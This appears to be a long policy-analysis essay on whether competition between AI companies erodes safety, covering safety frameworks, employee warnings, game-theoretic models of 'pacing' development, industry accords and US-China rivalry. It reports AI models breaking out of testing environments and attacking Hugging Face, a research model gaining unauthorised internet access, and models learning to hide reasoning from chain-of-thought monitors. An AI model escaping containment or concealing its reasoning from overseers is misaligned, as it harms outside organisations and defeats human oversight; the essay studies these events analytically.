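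In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some protections do much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what the others did.

### How standards could slide

There is a reasonable case for these clauses. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, a company that withholds its own model protects few people and loses customers to a less careful competitor. A company may also do more good by admitting in advance how it would act under pressure than by making a promise it would later break. In the assurance game described earlier, "I will hold back if you do" is a sensible policy, as long as rivals believe it.

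Small increases in risk add up when several companies reason this way. Suppose a reckless developer releases a model that creates a 10% chance of severe harm, and four others then relax their safeguards, each adding one percentage point. Each of the four could fairly call its own increase small, but together they raise the chance to 14%.

OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than its rival. This limits how far standards can fall, because no company could use such a clause to become the least careful. If every company had the same clause, standards could still sink to just above those of the least careful developer. They could sink again whenever an even less careful developer caught up, and OpenAI's clause includes no step for raising them afterwards. A capable model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards might be enough to start this decline.

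OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary safety decisions, where its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The person who decides how much a rival's release matters is therefore usually also responsible for keeping up with that rival.

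These clauses are the clearest evidence that competition has affected safety policy, because they give competition as the reason a company may lower a safeguard. But they do no harm until a company lowers one, and OpenAI would have to announce that it had.

OpenAI's framework has also been changing for other reasons. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting it after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, so rewriting it as a model approaches its strictest rules is less suspicious than it looks.

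### Warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented example of a company's conduct comes from a New York Times investigation, part of which appeared in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

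The reporters saw the emails, so this account does not rely only on unhappy employees' memories. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had channels for raising concerns. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the investigation by 杨 (2026).

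The executives' answer shows that they put a deadline ahead of better monitoring, but not why the deadline mattered so much. They may have feared that a rival would release first, or they may have wanted to keep to a schedule and thought the danger remote. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, gave two explanations, that OpenAI had expanded extraordinarily fast and that it cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed poor security and a sloppy training process that inclined the models towards dangerous behaviour. The emails also do not prove that the monitoring these employees wanted would have prevented the attack.

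Some employees warned OpenAI's leaders and board about lax security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some of these employees thought management was more interested in keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than in security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

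OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in security because it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. The company added that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate places with strict access controls.

Competition is an imperfect explanation for this case. The warnings began before ChatGPT set off the present commercial rush, so later rivalry cannot have started the problem. Poor security also helps rivals, who could steal the research, so a company that thought carefully about staying ahead would have protected it better. DePue's explanation still works if managers were thinking about the next release and not the longer contest. A simpler explanation also works, which is that a small research laboratory grew into a very large company without changing its habits.

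The evidence on testing is also ambiguous. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it released in 2023, when it was further ahead of its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* would predict this for a leader whose lead has shrunk. But OpenAI gave a technical reason in its framework for changing its methods, saying that it could now improve models more often, and with less new training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. A shorter review may be enough for a model that differs little from the last one, but competition may be why the company releases models so often.

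The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for preparing for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What employees say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and that they were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.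 Neither company immediately answered requests for comment, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases before he left the company. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI went from one launch to the next without the careful controls he thought necessary, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. He wanted AI companies to copy aviation and nuclear power, where several layers of protection stop a single human mistake from becoming a disaster. But he described haste and a bad company culture, which a company can have without competitors, so his account does not by itself show that competition weakened safety.

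People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. They also tend to describe a general atmosphere, and a specific example, such as a test that the company cancelled because a competitor was about to launch, would be stronger evidence.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has reason to defend the company, but he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Yet he said that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, because he believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He did not necessarily think a great acceleration was the right choice for researchers collectively.

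Pachocki's account is the most direct testimony that competition shapes what a company works on. He describes a step that OpenAI considers necessary for itself and that may be unwise for everyone together, as in the games in the first section. But his testimony is about the direction of research, and he says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it needs to. He also gives a reason for speed unrelated to market share: defenders will need powerful AI to protect computer systems against dangerous AI.

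Pachocki reports one weakening of safety that has mainly technical causes. OpenAI relies on reading its models' "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out before acting, to catch bad intentions. He writes that this is becoming less reliable because models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating it. They also mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise in training, and that supervision gives models an incentive to hide what they would be penalised for. A developer without competitors would face the same problem, although it might have more time to solve it.

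The prospectus Anthropic prepared for investors before selling shares to the public includes both the company's commercial plans and a warning of existential risk. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose every serious risk, so the warning is weak evidence about whether competition has made Anthropic less careful.

### Do markets reward safety?

Competition also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that customers would notice. A company that causes such an accident may lose customers and good researchers, and may face lawsuits. These losses matter more to a company that is about to offer shares to the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to do.

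OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this argument some support, because its accident set the company back. Constantin reports that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. In August a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). It did so despite competitive pressure. The company has said that the pause weakened its competitive position and that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

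If better monitoring would have prevented the attack, heeding the two employees' warnings would probably have been better for the company than what followed, even in the eyes of executives who cared only about winning. Ignoring the warnings may therefore have been more a misjudgement of the risk than a calculated sacrifice of safety. Competition could have contributed, since people with a deadline look less hard for reasons to delay.

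Legal liability could strengthen companies' incentive to heed written safety warnings, but it might also teach managers to discourage employees from writing them down. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of OpenAI, argued in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the reported warnings would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over the company's agents, and that punitive damages would be high. He compared the case to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for fires after rear-end collisions.

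Safety and commercial advantage sometimes favor the same decision. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid its models' chains of thought from customers mainly to avoid pressure to train the models to make their reasoning presentable. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from using the chains of thought to train their own models.

The market has a serious weakness as a defence against catastrophe, though, because most of OpenAI's spending came after the accident. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of containment and monitoring from research through to release. These are substantial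 changes, if they work as the company describes. But a company can learn this way only from accidents that it and its customers survive. The victims of the break-in were also outsiders, like the pedestrians in the Volkswagen example, and OpenAI might have paid much less if the attack had stayed secret.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of each company's release decisions. It would include how long each model spent in testing, how much computing power and staff time went into safety, how often safety staff asked for a delay, and how executives responded. Researchers could compare these records with the dates of rivals' launches.

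Each explanation predicts a different pattern in safety reviews. If competition is the main cause, reviews should get shorter when a rival is about to launch and longer when a company has a comfortable lead. If the cause is haste or poor management, reviews should be rushed whatever rivals are doing. If the cause is overconfidence, reviews should get shorter after a run of trouble-free releases and longer again after an accident. Unexpected launches by rivals would make the best test, since planned releases may coincide only because both companies made the same technical progress at the same time.

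Safety spending is also hard to interpret. A company that doubles its safety budget while tripling its research budget spends more on safety in dollars but less relative to research, and neither figure shows whether the safety team can stop a release. Records of executives refusing requests to delay a release would be better evidence, especially if they included the reasons given at the time. The companies hold nearly all of this information, so outsiders will get it only if employees leak it or if auditors, courts or regulators can demand it.

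## Can rival companies slow down together?

In Gan's model, where each company picks one pace and keeps to it, slowing down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. Real companies can watch one another and adjust, so each might slow down because it expects the others to do the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, work out when two firms that care only about profit would do this without government help.

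### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm in the model chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest it can go), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability stays the same while it pauses.

A safety threshold marks how capable AI can get before it becomes dangerous, given the state of alignment research and society's preparations. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as AI capability does at a firm moving at full speed.

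The risk of disaster depends on whichever firm is ahead. It is zero while the leader is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard, which may rise as the leader moves further above. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the hazard continues until safety catches up, because the dangerous system still exists.

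A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*). The firm's own progress raises this profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

"Racing" here means both firms develop at speed 1, and "pacing" means both develop at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold, so they run no risk.

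### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose the firms start level with each other at the threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant λ (lambda). Each firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*. If profits grow at a steady rate forever, their value today is the current yearly profit divided by *r* minus the growth rate. A constant hazard works like extra discounting, so it adds to the bottom of the fraction. For each unit of current profit, a firm therefore gets:

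- If both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))
- If both race: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the bottom of its fraction is no larger:

*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the risk that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. As an invented example, suppose α is 0.10, β is 0.06 and *g* is 0.5, with time in years. Profits then grow by about 4% a year if both firms race and 2% if both pace. Pacing is better if the hazard is at least 0.02, or roughly a 2% chance of disaster a year. With a hazard of 0.03 and a discount rate of 10%, pacing is worth 12.5 times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing is worth 11.1 times.

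If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, no single λ describes it. Fudenberg and Koh instead use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which a race from the threshold would be worth the same to the firms. The condition is otherwise unchanged.

The condition includes only the firms' own losses. If racing carries a 1.9% chance of disaster each year, both firms in the example would still prefer to race, even though the chance of disaster over ten years would be 17%.

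### Why racing can continue anyway

Now suppose the hazard is 3% a year, so both firms would be better off pacing. One firm is slightly ahead, at the threshold, and expects its rival to race whatever happens.

If the leader slows to half speed, its profit growth falls by 5 percentage points, which is half of α. If the rival slowed down too, its slower progress would restore 3 of those points, for a net loss of 2. But the rival keeps racing, so the leader does better to race too. Slowing down alone would lose it the full 5 points and avoid a 3% hazard only until the rival caught up and passed the threshold.

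Slowing down alone therefore pays only above a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.05 in the example. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

- With an effective hazard below 2% a year, the firms cannot keep up permanent pacing, because either could gain by racing even if the other paced.
- Between 2% and 5%, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Each firm does best to pace if it expects the other to join in, and to race if it expects the other to race.
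- Above 5%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but a strategy of always racing is not. A firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

The middle region is an assurance game played over time, and a small amount of trust may be enough to escape the race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing immediately. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396, which is 1.5% less. If the rival starts pacing then instead, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. The leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will join in.

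A firm that is behind and keeps racing may still be cooperating. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down or stops while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. The two pace together only once they are level, so the leader has to be willing to lose its lead.

Starting late can also make pacing impossible. If the leader is too far above the threshold, it prefers to keep racing, because it would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, losing growth and still facing the hazard while it waited.

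Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If *g* were 0.9 in the example, pacing would beat racing once the hazard reached 0.4% a year, instead of 2%. Racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1%, so faster safety research would not end the race by itself.

Firms can also threaten to race forever if their rival speeds up. This threat can sustain pacing when both firms prefer it to racing, but not when racing is worth more to them. Cooperation between firms isn't always safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh find that under some conditions, two firms make more money by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by staying on it.

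### Why hidden models make pacing harder

In the analysis so far, each firm knows exactly how capable its rival is. But real companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a model and when its rival can see it. During that delay, a firm can race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the firm that cheated has a lead it will keep.

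The longer the delay, the more a firm gains by cheating. Putting the numbers from the example into their formula, with a discount rate of 10% and a constant hazard, gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| **2.1%** | 5 months |
| **2.5%** | 2.2 years |
| **3%** | 4.8 years |
| **4%** | 12.5 years |

These delays look comfortably long because profits in the example grow slowly. If profit growth, discounting and risk were all ten times as high, each delay would be a tenth as long, and the 5 months in the top row would shrink to about two weeks. Above the higher cutoff, pacing can continue however long the delay is.

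This version of the model probably understates the problem, because it includes risk from an AI system only after the developer deploys it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during pre-release testing.

A firm can benefit from letting its rival see what it is building, because the rival then has less reason to suspect it and race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an "embedded evaluator" could help. This is an outside organisation, such as the testing group METR, that works inside a company and tracks its unreleased models.

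### From the July letter to the September essay

The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes the same obstacle as the model does: each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Senior signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can matter in the middle region, where a company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. But the signatories could not commit their employers to anything, and they asked for tools that would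 make it possible to slow down later.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress in capabilities now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. As Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, he feared that AI systems used to improve AI could advance faster than companies' ability to control them. He also pointed to the attacks by OpenAI's models. He did not propose a stop, and wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

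*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the three steps of Amodei's plan. First, companies would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

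His rivals answered quickly. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing development. Fudenberg and Koh add that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support.

These replies are weak evidence that the companies would slow down together. The chief executives risked little by agreeing in public, and even a company that meant to keep racing would have a reason to praise restraint, since it would gain if its rivals slowed down. Still, the replies made it harder for any of them to justify racing by saying nobody else was interested in slowing down.

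### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its work temporarily. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a later pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

The pauses delayed OpenAI, so they are better evidence of its willingness to slow down than Altman's words are. But the September pause was a response to a problem at OpenAI, much as an airline might ground its planes after a fault, and its end didn't depend on what any rival did. In the model, a firm paces over a long period because it expects its rival to pace as well.

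OpenAI also delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards, according to Gibson. A launch delay protects customers and the public from the new model, but it slows the race only if development slows too. If the company keeps improving the model in private, the gap between its hidden and public models grows, and rivals know less about how far ahead it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a wider gap makes pacing harder to sustain.

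### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
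- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

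A company could follow all four layers and still develop AI as fast as it can. Its outside auditor would report to the company's own board, so rivals would not learn from the audit whether the company was secretly racing.

The accord could still make pacing easier later. If governments or companies adopted a limit on the speed of development, auditors already working inside the companies could check compliance. The regular meetings could also help companies agree on what counts as dangerous. The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much was left to do. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

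### Anthropic's delay and the waiting period

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Other research and development continues. It also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated how much time these steps would gain. In the group's modelling, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A company that keeps doing research during the delay loses much less than six weeks of progress.

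The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait delays the use of each new model to help build the next one, which is what speeds up the race.

In the same essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would require this wait. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. The outline also includes risk assessments, mandatory outside testing and embedded evaluators. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

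Lifland estimates that a 60–90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how far behind safety is. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices and slowing down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch. He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international deal.

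In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Lifland's view implies a slow-moving threshold that companies risk moving far beyond. If *g* were 0.1 in the earlier example, firms would prefer pacing to racing only once the hazard reached 3.6% a year. Someone who expects safety research to be slow therefore has more reason to want a long slowdown but less reason to expect companies to choose one voluntarily.

### Would pacing protect the companies already ahead?

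Market leaders often benefit from rules that make it hard for others to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that such a company should set the pace, or that the industry should regulate itself.

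Pacing can reduce the leader's advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower catches up. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so a company well behind the frontier could continue as before. Other parts of the plan might favour large companies, because a small developer that reached the frontier would have less revenue to pay for audits and embedded evaluators.

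Amodei's views on state law and liability also count against the suspicion that he wants regulation to protect his company. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says that in most areas states should remain free to pass stricter safety laws than the federal government, and that a company that complies with the law should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. A company that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits.

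In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, firms race less when there are fewer of them. A rule that kept newcomers out could therefore make a catastrophe less likely while making Anthropic and OpenAI richer, so we can't judge Amodei's policy by his motives alone.

Karpf's question about who sets the pace is harder to answer. If left to choose for themselves, the firms in the earlier example would keep racing despite a 17% chance of disaster over ten years. Mowshowitz has a related worry about Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry and setting an example for others. Competitors may copy its safety practices, but they also have to race faster to keep up, and Mowshowitz thinks the practices are still far from good enough.

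### Antitrust law

Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Customers could reasonably object to a joint slowdown because they would get better AI later and might pay more for what already exists.

Claiming that the agreement is for public safety may not help. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction, but the Court refused to make a general exception for dangerous goods and services.

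The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this problem because they never make an agreement. Each sets its own speed after watching the other, which US law generally allows if companies decide independently. Anthropic can also delay its own training run without anyone's permission. It would be riskier for companies to talk directly about how long to delay. Under the White House Accord they can discuss safety standards, but a president's informal approval would not protect them if those discussions turned into a deal on release dates.

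Companies that want to coordinate openly can lower their antitrust risk by describing their plan to the Justice Department and asking whether it would object. They can also lobby together for a law, because the courts protect joint lobbying as a form of petitioning the government. If Congress imposed a common rule, companies would not need to agree on a pace among themselves. The antitrust problem is therefore a stronger objection to a private pact than to the legislation Amodei proposes.

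### Competitors outside the agreement

Two companies that slow down together can lose their lead to a third that does not. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind the American companies and works at full speed while they work at half speed. It gains half a year of progress on them every year, so it catches up after one year. If they stop completely, it catches up in six months.

Until then, the Americans can reduce the risk by slowing down, because the hazard in the model depends on the most capable system. Once the third firm passes the threshold, their restraint no longer keeps everyone safe. A lead therefore gives them only limited time. That may be enough for Amodei, who wants to slow down through one dangerous period and would use export controls to keep China behind. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far more than a lead would provide, so he considers international coordination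 likely to be essential.

Neither the Chinese nor the American government showed much enthusiasm for coordination in September. China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). Trump rejected calls for cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

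### How would anyone check?

Rivals can see when a company releases a model, but they can't easily see whether it has slowed its research. A training run that starts six weeks late looks much the same to outsiders as one that starts on time, unless the company discloses the delay.

Embedded evaluators are the most direct answer. Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access in September, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work. An evaluator with an employee's access could find out when a training run began and whether staff were using a new model for research during a waiting period.

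But if the evaluators report only to the company, a competitor has no more reason to trust it than before. If they publish everything, they may reveal research that competitors could use to catch up or that criminals could misuse. A workable arrangement might let them publish a few facts, such as how capable the company's best internal model is and whether the company has kept to its waiting period, while keeping the methods secret.

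A government agency could also collect this information from every company. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress protect whistleblowers and require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated AI research. It also recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre.

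Some limits would be easier to check than others. Amodei would let the government block models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards, which requires judging how dangerous each model is. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but thinks people will inevitably contest these judgements because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He sees more promise in capping the computing power companies may use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

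### Which conditions did the companies meet?

The companies made the most progress on expectations. After September, each knew that the leaders of its main rivals had publicly accepted the case for slowing down. In the middle region of the model, even modest confidence that rivals will join in can make slowing down worthwhile. But no company made a clear offer, such as a promise to run at half speed for as long as the others did.

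The companies made some progress on visibility, mainly through Anthropic's evaluators. The White House Accord calls for outside evaluators at all six companies, but it does not require a company to tell its competitors how capable an unreleased model is.

The companies have no shared safety threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know exactly where the threshold is and how fast it moves, so each can tell when the other has crossed it. Real companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. If OpenAI thinks one of its AI models is safe and Anthropic thinks it is dangerous, OpenAI can release it without believing that it has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic may still respond by racing.

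The risk also may not be high enough to make pacing profitable. AI companies' revenue is growing far faster than in the example above, so they have more to lose by slowing down. If profits grew by 50% a year under racing and 25% under pacing, pacing would be more profitable only if the hazard reached 0.25 a year, or about a 22% chance of disaster in the first year. The model is a poor guide to such a boom, because it assumes that growth continues at the same rate forever and that firms discount the future faster than their profits grow. But it shows how executives could sincerely fear a disaster and still expect to gain by racing.

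Anthropic's delay comes closest to the leader's move in the pacing equilibrium, in which the company in front slows down and lets others catch up. Lifland estimates that Anthropic loses only a few days of progress, so it can test its rivals' intentions without giving up much. The rivals' next training runs will be better evidence of those intentions than their statements in September. If they use the six weeks to catch up and then slow down too, the delay will have started a joint slowdown, but if they keep going, Anthropic will have less reason to try again.

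## How could rivalry between governments end in catastrophe, and can they agree to avoid it?

Even if American AI companies slowed down together, Chinese developers could still catch up, so a long slowdown probably requires both governments to agree. A government that is losing the race can also use its military to attack the country that is winning, whereas a losing company can only try to go faster.

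### Why states fight wars that both could avoid

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as territory. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning the whole prize, and each side loses 10 from the war, whoever wins.

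- A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war.
- B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from war.

A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50 to war. B prefers any settlement that gives it more than 30, which leaves A less than 70. Both sides therefore do better than war with any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

Now suppose B is developing AI that will raise its chance of winning to 0.9. Once the AI is ready, B can expect 80 from war, so it will leave A no more than 20 in a settlement. A can get 50 by fighting now, so to prevent the war, B would have to promise A at least 50 after the AI arrives. Both sides would gain from that promise, but A knows that B would have no reason to keep it once B was strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to agree because one cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later.

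In this example, A attacks because its expected winnings are about to fall by 50, more than the 20 that war would cost the two sides together. If war cost each side 25 or more, A would do at least as well by waiting.

If the prize yields its value gradually, B could also compensate A in advance by letting it take everything the prize yields until the AI is ready. If a third of the value comes before then, A gets 33 at first and up to 17 of the rest, which matches the 50 it could get by attacking. If the AI arrives sooner, B cannot offer enough, so a sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size.

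A may also doubt that the AI will work. If B offers the most it can whether or not the AI works, A gets 70 if the AI fails and 20 if it succeeds. A then does better by waiting if it thinks the chance of success is below 40%.

Wars can also start because one side has private information. Suppose B might have a secret AI cyberweapon that raises its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. Without the weapon, B would let A have 70 of the 100 at stake. With it, B would fight unless it got at least 50, and A could expect only 30 from that war. A can demand 50, which B will accept either way, or demand 70 and risk war. If A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B has the weapon, demanding 70 gets A 60 on average, so A accepts a one-in-four risk of war.

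B can't prevent this just by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would say the same if it were bluffing. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might show A which flaw to repair in its own software.

### The security dilemma

Two states can come into conflict even if neither wants to attack. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, and the second state's response makes the first less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

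Advanced AI fits the second condition well. A model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that led to them.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could make the same argument about American models.

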